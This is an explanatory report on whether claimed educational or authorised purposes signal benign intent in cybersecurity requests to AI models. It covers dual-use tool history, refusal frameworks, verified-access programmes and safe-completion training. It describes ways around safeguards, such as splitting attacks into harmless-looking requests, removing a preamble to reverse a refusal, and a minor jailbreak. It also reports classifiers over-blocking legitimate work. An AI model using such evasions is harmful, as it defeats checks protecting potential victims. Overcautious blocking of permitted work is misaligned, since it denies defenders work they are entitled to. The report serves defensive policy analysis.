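An honest claim can come from someone who is helping a malicious project without knowing it. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers. Most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive science and would have said so sincerely. A stated purpose is direct evidence only of what the user believes, not of what the work is for.

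Anthropic concludes that nobody can reliably tell what a user intends when the work is very technical and has both good and harmful uses. It makes this point about biology, to argue for giving vetted users separate access. Its own cases give some reason for caution about vetting too, since a user who intends harm can really be an enrolled student or a researcher who has reported bugs.

### Tools published or sold for a legitimate purpose

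Stated purposes were unreliable long before chatbots. In August 2015 Utku Sen, a Turkish security researcher, published a working ransomware program called Hidden Tear on GitHub. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that an attacker can demand payment for unlocking them. Sen described the program as educational and warned people not to use it for crime. Within months, the security company Trend Micro found criminals spreading a modified version through a hacked website in Paraguay.

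Sen later said that he had left a weakness in the encryption on purpose, so that victims of copycats could recover their files. He had put a backdoor in the control panel of a second program, EDA2, for the same reason. When criminals used EDA2, their web host deleted their account, along with the keys that would have unlocked the victims' files.

Sen's stated purpose could have been true, but it explained only why he wrote the program, not why a stranger would download it. Any tutorial's stated purpose has the same limit. A model that has learned to associate educational framing with honest authors has learned about people who publish such material, but the person making a request is usually a reader.

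Cobalt Strike, a commercial program that penetration testers use to imitate an intruder, shows the same separation between a maker and its users. Its owner, now called Fortra, screens customers. This meaningfully limited who could buy the program, but for a long time it did little to control who used it, because criminals ran pirated copies. The security company Proofpoint counted 161% more malicious use of the program in 2020 than in 2019, and in 2023 Microsoft linked pirated copies to more than 68 ransomware attacks on healthcare organisations. Microsoft and Fortra then obtained a court order against the servers the criminals were using, and in 2025 Fortra reported that the number of unauthorised copies it could observe had fallen by 80% in two years.

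The stated purpose of attack-for-hire websites was usually false from the start. These sites flood a target with traffic until it stops working, and many advertise this as "stress testing" for people who want to know how much traffic their own servers can handle. Webstresser, which European police shut down in 2018, had more than 136,000 registered users and had carried out about 4 million attacks. When American authorities seized 48 similar domains in 2022, the FBI called the testing claims a pretence. It had read thousands of messages in which operators and customers made clear that the customers weren't attacking their own computers.

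A real testing company can ask customers to prove that they control the target. The attack sites typically asked customers only to agree to terms of service, which supported the operator's claim to be offering a testing service but didn't distinguish a server's owner from someone planning to attack it.

Spyware sellers have used parental control in a similar way. In 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission brought its first case against a maker of spyware apps, Retina-X, which marketed them for monitoring children and employees. Buyers could install the apps on another adult's phone and secretly track that person's messages and location. The settlement required the company to get a written statement from each buyer that the purpose was lawful. It also required the app to show an icon on the phone, which only a parent could remove from a child's device. A dishonest buyer can easily sign the statement,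 although it might make a lie easier to punish. The icon is more useful because it makes secret use harder whatever the buyer has promised.

Attackers who work with AI still use defenders' tools. According to Anthropic, the Chinese espionage group of 2025 relied overwhelmingly on open-source penetration-testing programs and wrote little malware. At least two of the groups in Anthropic's 2026 report used publicly available systems that let AI agents carry out penetration tests. Google's May 2026 report describes a case in which training material itself went into a model's prompt. Attackers experimented with an add-on for Claude that draws on more than 85,000 real flaws that honest researchers reported to the Chinese platform WooYun between 2010 and 2016. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group, such examples can steer a model towards flaws it might otherwise overlook.

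These histories show that bad actors use legitimate labels, but they don't show how much such a label changes the odds that a user's intent is benign. Police and security companies count attacks, victims and pirated copies, but nobody counted how many people downloaded Hidden Tear to study it, or how many parents used a monitoring app only on their own children's phones.

### What the available records leave out

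*What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (Anthropic, 2026), the largest published study of attackers who use AI, examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 560 (67.3%) had used AI to prepare attacks, for example by writing malware, and 54 (6.5%) had used it to move through a network after breaking in. A count of how many users claimed a legitimate purpose could supply half of the ratio, but Anthropic's summary of the study doesn't give one.

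If a count found that 60% of the 832 accounts had made such a claim, the margin of error from chance would be about 3 percentage points. But the accounts were not a random sample of attackers. Anthropic could ban only the attackers it had noticed, and it chose these 832 from the accounts it had banned because their records had enough detail.

That selection could distort the result in either direction. Suppose 600 of 1,000 attackers claim a legitimate purpose, and the claim helps them stay hidden, so the company catches 10% of them and 30% of the other 400. Of the 180 accounts it bans, 60 will have made the claim, so the company will estimate that a third of attackers do so, when the true figure is 60%. If 40% of benign users make the claim, the estimated ratio of the attackers' rate to the benign users' rate will be 0.83 instead of 1.5, and the company will mistake a sign of malice for a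 sign of good faith. The company would instead overestimate the ratio if investigators had learned to look for familiar pretexts and so caught more of the people who used them.

Individual case studies are even less representative. Anthropic describes the cases in its September report as the most notable and novel ones, and says they "aren't typical misuse". A case study is more likely to feature an attacker who fooled a model with a false claim than one who asked a dull question and got an answer.

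The competition data has the opposite limitation, since it contains only defenders. Roughly 5% of their prompts included an authorisation claim. Dividing a figure from the misuse reports by this one would mean very little, because the 5% is a share of prompts, while misuse reports describe people or whole campaigns, and one claim at the start of a conversation may cover hundreds of later requests. The students were also using models from 2024 in a contest where they had little time to explain themselves, whereas a consultant who has run into refusals all week might give a reason every time.

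Only the companies that run the models have records of both malicious and benign users. A company could take a random sample of accounts that asked about attack techniques and have investigators judge each one by its later activity, without seeing any stated purpose. It could then compare how often the malicious and benign accounts had claimed an educational or defensive purpose. If 1% of these accounts were malicious, a sample of 10,000 would contain only about 100 malicious ones, and investigators would misjudge some of those, so the estimate would be rough. It would also go out of date as attackers responded to changes in the model. No company is known to have published such a comparison.

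A model's training data may be just as one-sided. Tutorials and course pages on the web rarely mention readers who turned out to be criminals, so pretraining data probably includes many stated purposes that look honest and few that prove false. Data from misuse investigations would include mostly false ones. Google reports using the capture-the-flag case to strengthen both its classifiers and Gemini, though it doesn't describe the training examples. If a developer trained a model on false claims without adding the same requests accompanied by honest claims, the model could learn that people who mention a competition are usually lying, much as Campbell's team suspect models have learned to distrust claims of authorisation.

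## Refusal rules that rest on content or verified identity

A developer can set a refusal rule by weighing the damage an answer would do in the wrong hands against its value to an honest user. Refusing is the better choice when:

chance of malice × harm > chance of good faith × benefit

Harm here means the extra damage the answer makes possible, so it is small if an attacker could easily get the same help elsewhere. In the invented example of 100,000 requesters, 2.9% of those who claimed a legitimate purpose were malicious, compared with 0.5% of those who made no claim. There were 33 honest claimants for every malicious one, so refusing claimants would be justified only if the harm from answering a malicious one were more than 33 times the benefit of answering an honest one. For people who made no claim, the harm would have to be more than 198 times the benefit.

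The claim therefore affects the decision only when harm is between 33 and 198 times the benefit. Among people who asked about attack techniques, the range shrinks to 6.75 to 10.5 times, and within it only people who make the claim should get an answer. For most requests, a good estimate of harm and benefit is probably more useful than knowing the stated purpose.

A developer who distrusts stated purposes can make that estimate from the request itself, check who the user is, or have the model give a less harmful answer.

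### Scoring the request

Linder and colleagues developed their content-based framework at Irregular, an AI security company. Security experts wrote benign, dual-use and malicious requests and labelled them while ignoring any stated purpose. They then looked for pairs of requests with the same labels that a sensible policy might treat differently, and revised the labels until they found no more obvious pairs, which produced five dimensions.

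The table shows how the experts scored one defensive request. The user wants a script that searches a company's Amazon cloud account for common security mistakes, to check whether a new security product detects them.

| Dimension | What it measures | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack the model would carry out | Primary execution |
| Offensive risk | Likely harm if the user is malicious | Low |
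| Technical complexity | Security expertise shown in the answer | Practitioner (about 3 to 10 years' experience) |
| Defensive benefit | How much the answer could improve security | Moderate |
| Expected frequency for legitimate users | How often honest users ask for this | Quite common |

These scores supply most of the information the decision rule needs. Contribution and complexity indicate how much the answer would help an attacker succeed, and risk indicates the damage that would follow. Benefit and frequency indicate the value to defenders. None of the scores measures how often malicious users make the same request. Linder's team suggest adding this measure, and say that the ratio of offensive to defensive use may matter more than the frequency of defensive use alone.

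The framework leaves the refusal policy to the developer. The strictest of the team's three example policies allows only requests with low risk and at least moderate benefit. It would allow the cloud script but not a request to review a company's domain-name settings and suggest safer ones. The experts thought such a review would contribute almost nothing to an attack but scored its risk as medium. Linder's team agree that this policy is too restrictive.

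The framework can distinguish requests that existing classifications group together. Two of the team's prompts ask how to make software start automatically, one on Windows and the other on a Cisco Meraki network device. MITRE ATT&CK classifies both as the same technique. The experts scored the Windows request as low risk, simple and quite common among legitimate users, and the Cisco request as medium risk, expert-level and quite uncommon.

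Judging content is still subjective. The experts disagreed about how much skill some tasks require, and some of their scores are hard to reconcile. One request is for an intrusion detection system that raises no alerts about a chosen range of addresses, and another is for a similar exception in a network monitoring system. The experts scored the first as low risk and the second as medium, though either exception could hide data theft.

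### When only the preamble changes

In the team's paired test, three frontier models refused a request to gather credentials from cloud storage and wipe the logs when it had an openly malicious preamble, but complied when it didn't. The experts judged that the request would carry out core steps of credential theft and that legitimate users would rarely make it. By their scores, the models should have refused both times. The test used only one pair of prompts, so it shows that removing a preamble can reverse a refusal, but not how often this happens.

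Linder's team conclude that refusals should depend on technical content, not stated intent. But a stated malicious purpose can be informative even if a stated benign one isn't. Suppose 5% of attackers state a malicious purpose, and 0.01% of benign users do too, perhaps as a joke or for a story. If 1% of all requesters are malicious, about 83% of the people who state such a purpose are malicious. Refusing them would be right whenever the harm from helping a malicious requester was more than about a fifth of the benefit from helping a benign one.

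A developer can have a model refuse users who admit to bad intentions without having it trust users who claim good ones. But an attacker can leave out the admission, so the model still has to judge the rest of the request.

Splitting an attack into small requests is a more serious problem for content scoring. Each request may contribute little to the attack, even though the whole series carries it out, as happened in the Chinese espionage campaign of 2025. Linder's team call their framework "necessary but not sufficient" for this reason. They recommend combining it with controls based on a user's earlier requests as well, though they expect these controls to catch only some split attacks.

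### Anthropic's four categories

The classifiers on Fable 5 apply a content-based rule in a commercial product. Anthropic trains them to distinguish four categories of security work.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, evading antivirus software | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development, persistence | Block until Anthropic can better control access |
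| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Secure coding, incident response, malware reverse engineering, certifications and education | Allow |

Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly use some of the prohibited techniques. It blocks the techniques anyway because they are far more useful to attackers than to defenders and can do great harm. Under the decision rule, the harm outweighs the benefit by so much that a user's stated purpose would rarely change the answer.

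Anthropic says the difference between legitimate and harmful high-risk work lies in "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". A classifier with access only to the conversation can't establish either, so Fable 5 blocks this work for everyone.

Training for a certificate can fall into two categories. Preparing for the Offensive Security Certified Professional exam, for example, is both certification work and penetration testing. If the classifier treats a request for help with the exam as certification work, an attacker can pretend to be a candidate, but if it treats the request as penetration testing, it will block real candidates. Anthropic's list doesn't specify which category should take precedence.

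For Fable 5, Anthropic widened the "safety margin", the large share of low-risk work that is blocked. The margin also limits the damage from jailbreaks, prompts that get past a model's safeguards. A minor jailbreak may unlock only tasks inside the margin, which were unlikely to be dangerous. Anthropic considers the bypass that Amazon's researchers found a minor jailbreak of this kind, because less capable models could find the same flaws.

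Anthropic narrowed the restrictions with Opus 5 in July 2026. Anyone can use that model to look for flaws in source code, the form in which programmers write software, but Anthropic still blocks users from looking for flaws in compiled programs, the form that computers run. Defenders usually have their own source code, while attackers often have only the compiled program, so the type of file is some evidence of whether the user is a defender or an attacker. This evidence is weaker for open-source software, because attackers can read that code too.

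The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, reports Anthropic's claim that the new classifiers trigger 85% less often. On the FrontierBench benchmark, they triggered in 5% of cases, down from 42%. In Anthropic's own tests, they caught nearly as many harmful requests as Fable 5's classifiers did. Much of the extra blocking had apparently stopped legitimate work without adding much protection.

### Checking who the user is

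Verified access is meant to directly reduce the chance that a user is malicious. In the earlier example, only 0.04% of people who passed the check were malicious, or one for every 2,475 honest people. Refusing them would be justified only if the harm from helping one malicious person were more than 2,475 times the benefit of helping one honest person. No company is known to have measured how many attackers get through a real check.

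Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has had three tiers since October 2026, each of which relaxes the safeguards for different work.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main uses | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Authorised testing of systems such as power grids |
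| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

Individuals need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations supply their registration details and describe their security work. For Red Team Access, a testing company can cite an industry accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a flaw. A small company without such proof needs at least a year of business registration, public information about its services, two testers with offensive security certificates, and a redacted report, work agreement or client reference. The programme therefore accepts a training certificate only alongside other evidence.

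Some of the checks still rely on the applicant's word. An organisation with its own red team must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. This is an authorisation claim, though the organisation could lose its access if the claim is false. Anthropic also requires separate approval for work on customers' systems.

OpenAI's equivalent programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, reduces refusals for approved defenders. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) gives the example of a request to write an exploit for a published flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. The ordinary GPT-5.5 declined but offered to help detect the flaw, while the version for approved users wrote the exploit. That version declined when the user asked for a test on a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI trained mainly to be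 more permissive, wrote a program to attack the site and tried it on a local test service.

The request for a live test contained no proof that the user had permission to attack the website, and OpenAI's vetting of the account couldn't provide any. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) makes the related point that when AI agents need approval before they act, a system can verify that an action follows a rule but can only estimate what the user intends.

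OpenAI has since reorganised the programme into two tiers. In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that Daybreak Blue gave defenders GPT-5.6 Sol with fewer restrictions, and that Daybreak Red added a specialised model for more advanced work. By late November, OpenAI was applying its standard safeguards to Blue users of GPT-6.2 Astra. Reduced refusals on that model require Red access, which individuals can't apply for.

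### What verification costs

Verification takes time that a defender may not have. A two-day review is no help to someone who applies during a break-in, and the wait for Red Team Access could outlast a short testing contract. Organisations can avoid the delay by applying in advance, but approved users may still find permitted work blocked.

Data retention is another drawback, especially for researchers who have found security flaws they haven't disclosed. Anthropic generally requires it so that the company can look for misuse, though it exempts some organisations. OpenAI's programme doesn't include zero data retention by default. But stored records let a company examine a user's requests together, which is the best available defence against an attack split into harmless-looking parts.

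Some legitimate defenders can't get access at all. An earlier edition of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lists reasons for rejecting an organisation, including the legal environment it works in and the risk that someone could force it to share its access. Anthropic is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, and it reviews every applicant for Specialized Access with the US government. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that selective access gives the two companies a say in which defenders have the best tools.

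Students may get less access through these programmes than employees of testing companies. Someone preparing alone for a penetration-testing exam can get Defense Access but not Red Team Access, even with proof of enrolment. A university could apply on behalf of its students, but it would have to meet the same requirements as other organisations, including background checks.

The argument for accepting these drawbacks is that the alternatives are worse for at least one group. Blocking exploit development for everyone deprives professional testers of a useful tool, while allowing it for everyone helps attackers. In *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows*, OpenAI argues for getting advanced models to trusted defenders before attackers use similar abilities at scale. Verification can give established organisations that access, but it helps students and independent researchers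 much less.

### Limiting what the answer contains

A model can also reduce the harm of an answer by leaving out operational detail. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to do this. The earlier model o3 had learned to refuse or comply based on the apparent intent of a prompt. It gave full instructions for igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance when the question read like an engineering problem, but refused to give the same information when the user began "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance".

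The newer training has two stages. In the first, the model learns from examples to choose between a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that suggests alternatives. In the second, it responds to more prompts, and reward models score each response from 0 to 1 for safety and for helpfulness. The reward is the product of the two scores.

Suppose a user asks for an exploit that OpenAI's policy forbids. A working exploit might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, giving a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, giving a reward of 0.1. An explanation of the flaw and how to fix it might score 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, giving a reward of 0.6, so training would favour the explanation.

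Yuan's team tested the method by training two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training, one with the new method and the other with refusal training. The team used about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT on subjects including crime, hate speech and private information. The new version's responses were safer on dual-use prompts and about equally safe on malicious ones, and its safe responses were more helpful. In a separate comparison on prompts about illicit behaviour, human reviewers found the new version's answer more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained version's 30% of the time.

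The evidence for cybersecurity is weaker because the results combine it with other illicit subjects. On malicious prompts in this combined category, the new version was slightly less safe than the refusal-trained one, though the team think the extra failures were probably less severe. Newer models may do better, since OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones.

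Partial answers suit some security work better than others. A student may need only a general explanation of ransomware. But a tester checking whether a flaw is exploitable needs a working exploit rather than a description of one. An agent asked to run an attack either runs the command or doesn't, so it can't make the attack safe by leaving out detail.

Yuan's team kept some role for intent in the policy. If a user clearly expresses a wish to do harm, the model should refuse even general information that it would give to others. Anthropic likewise forbids requests with a stated malicious intent in every tier of its verification programme.

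Refusals can also be more helpful without becoming partial answers. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a method that steers a model's responses towards explanations and constructive alternatives without changing which requests it refuses.

### How much the model still has to judge

A model that learned from web text to associate attack techniques with education could still do so under a content-based rule. If most pages about a technique are coursework, the model might overestimate how often legitimate users ask for help with it. Linder's team say frequency scores should probably come from collected data instead of expert opinion. Real usage records would also be a better basis for estimating legitimate use than what a model learned from the web.

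A separate classifier doesn't necessarily remove this influence. On Opus 5, a probe examines the model's own activations and passes suspicious conversations to another trained model, so what Opus 5 learned in pretraining could affect what the probe detects. Anthropic trains the system on examples of harmful exchanges, which could correct a misleading association fully or only partly.

Safe-completion training makes the user's intent less important, but the model still has to recognise which details would help an attacker. If it associates a technique with coursework, it could treat those details as safer than they are.

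Verified access depends least on what the model has learned about legitimacy, because the company decides what kind of work to permit before the conversation starts. A penetration tester with Red Team Access doesn't need to prove in the conversation that the job is real. The model's judgement still matters for requests outside the permitted work. While preparing to release Astra with limited access to its most advanced cyber abilities, OpenAI also trained the model to refuse harmful cyber requests more reliably.

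The framing of a request matters more when a model has no outside checks. When Anthropic tested Opus 5 without its additional production safeguards, the failures in several subjects were concentrated in requests presented as mock-ups, fiction or role-play. Open-weight models can run permanently without such safeguards, so whether they refuse depends on their training and on any changes the user makes to them.
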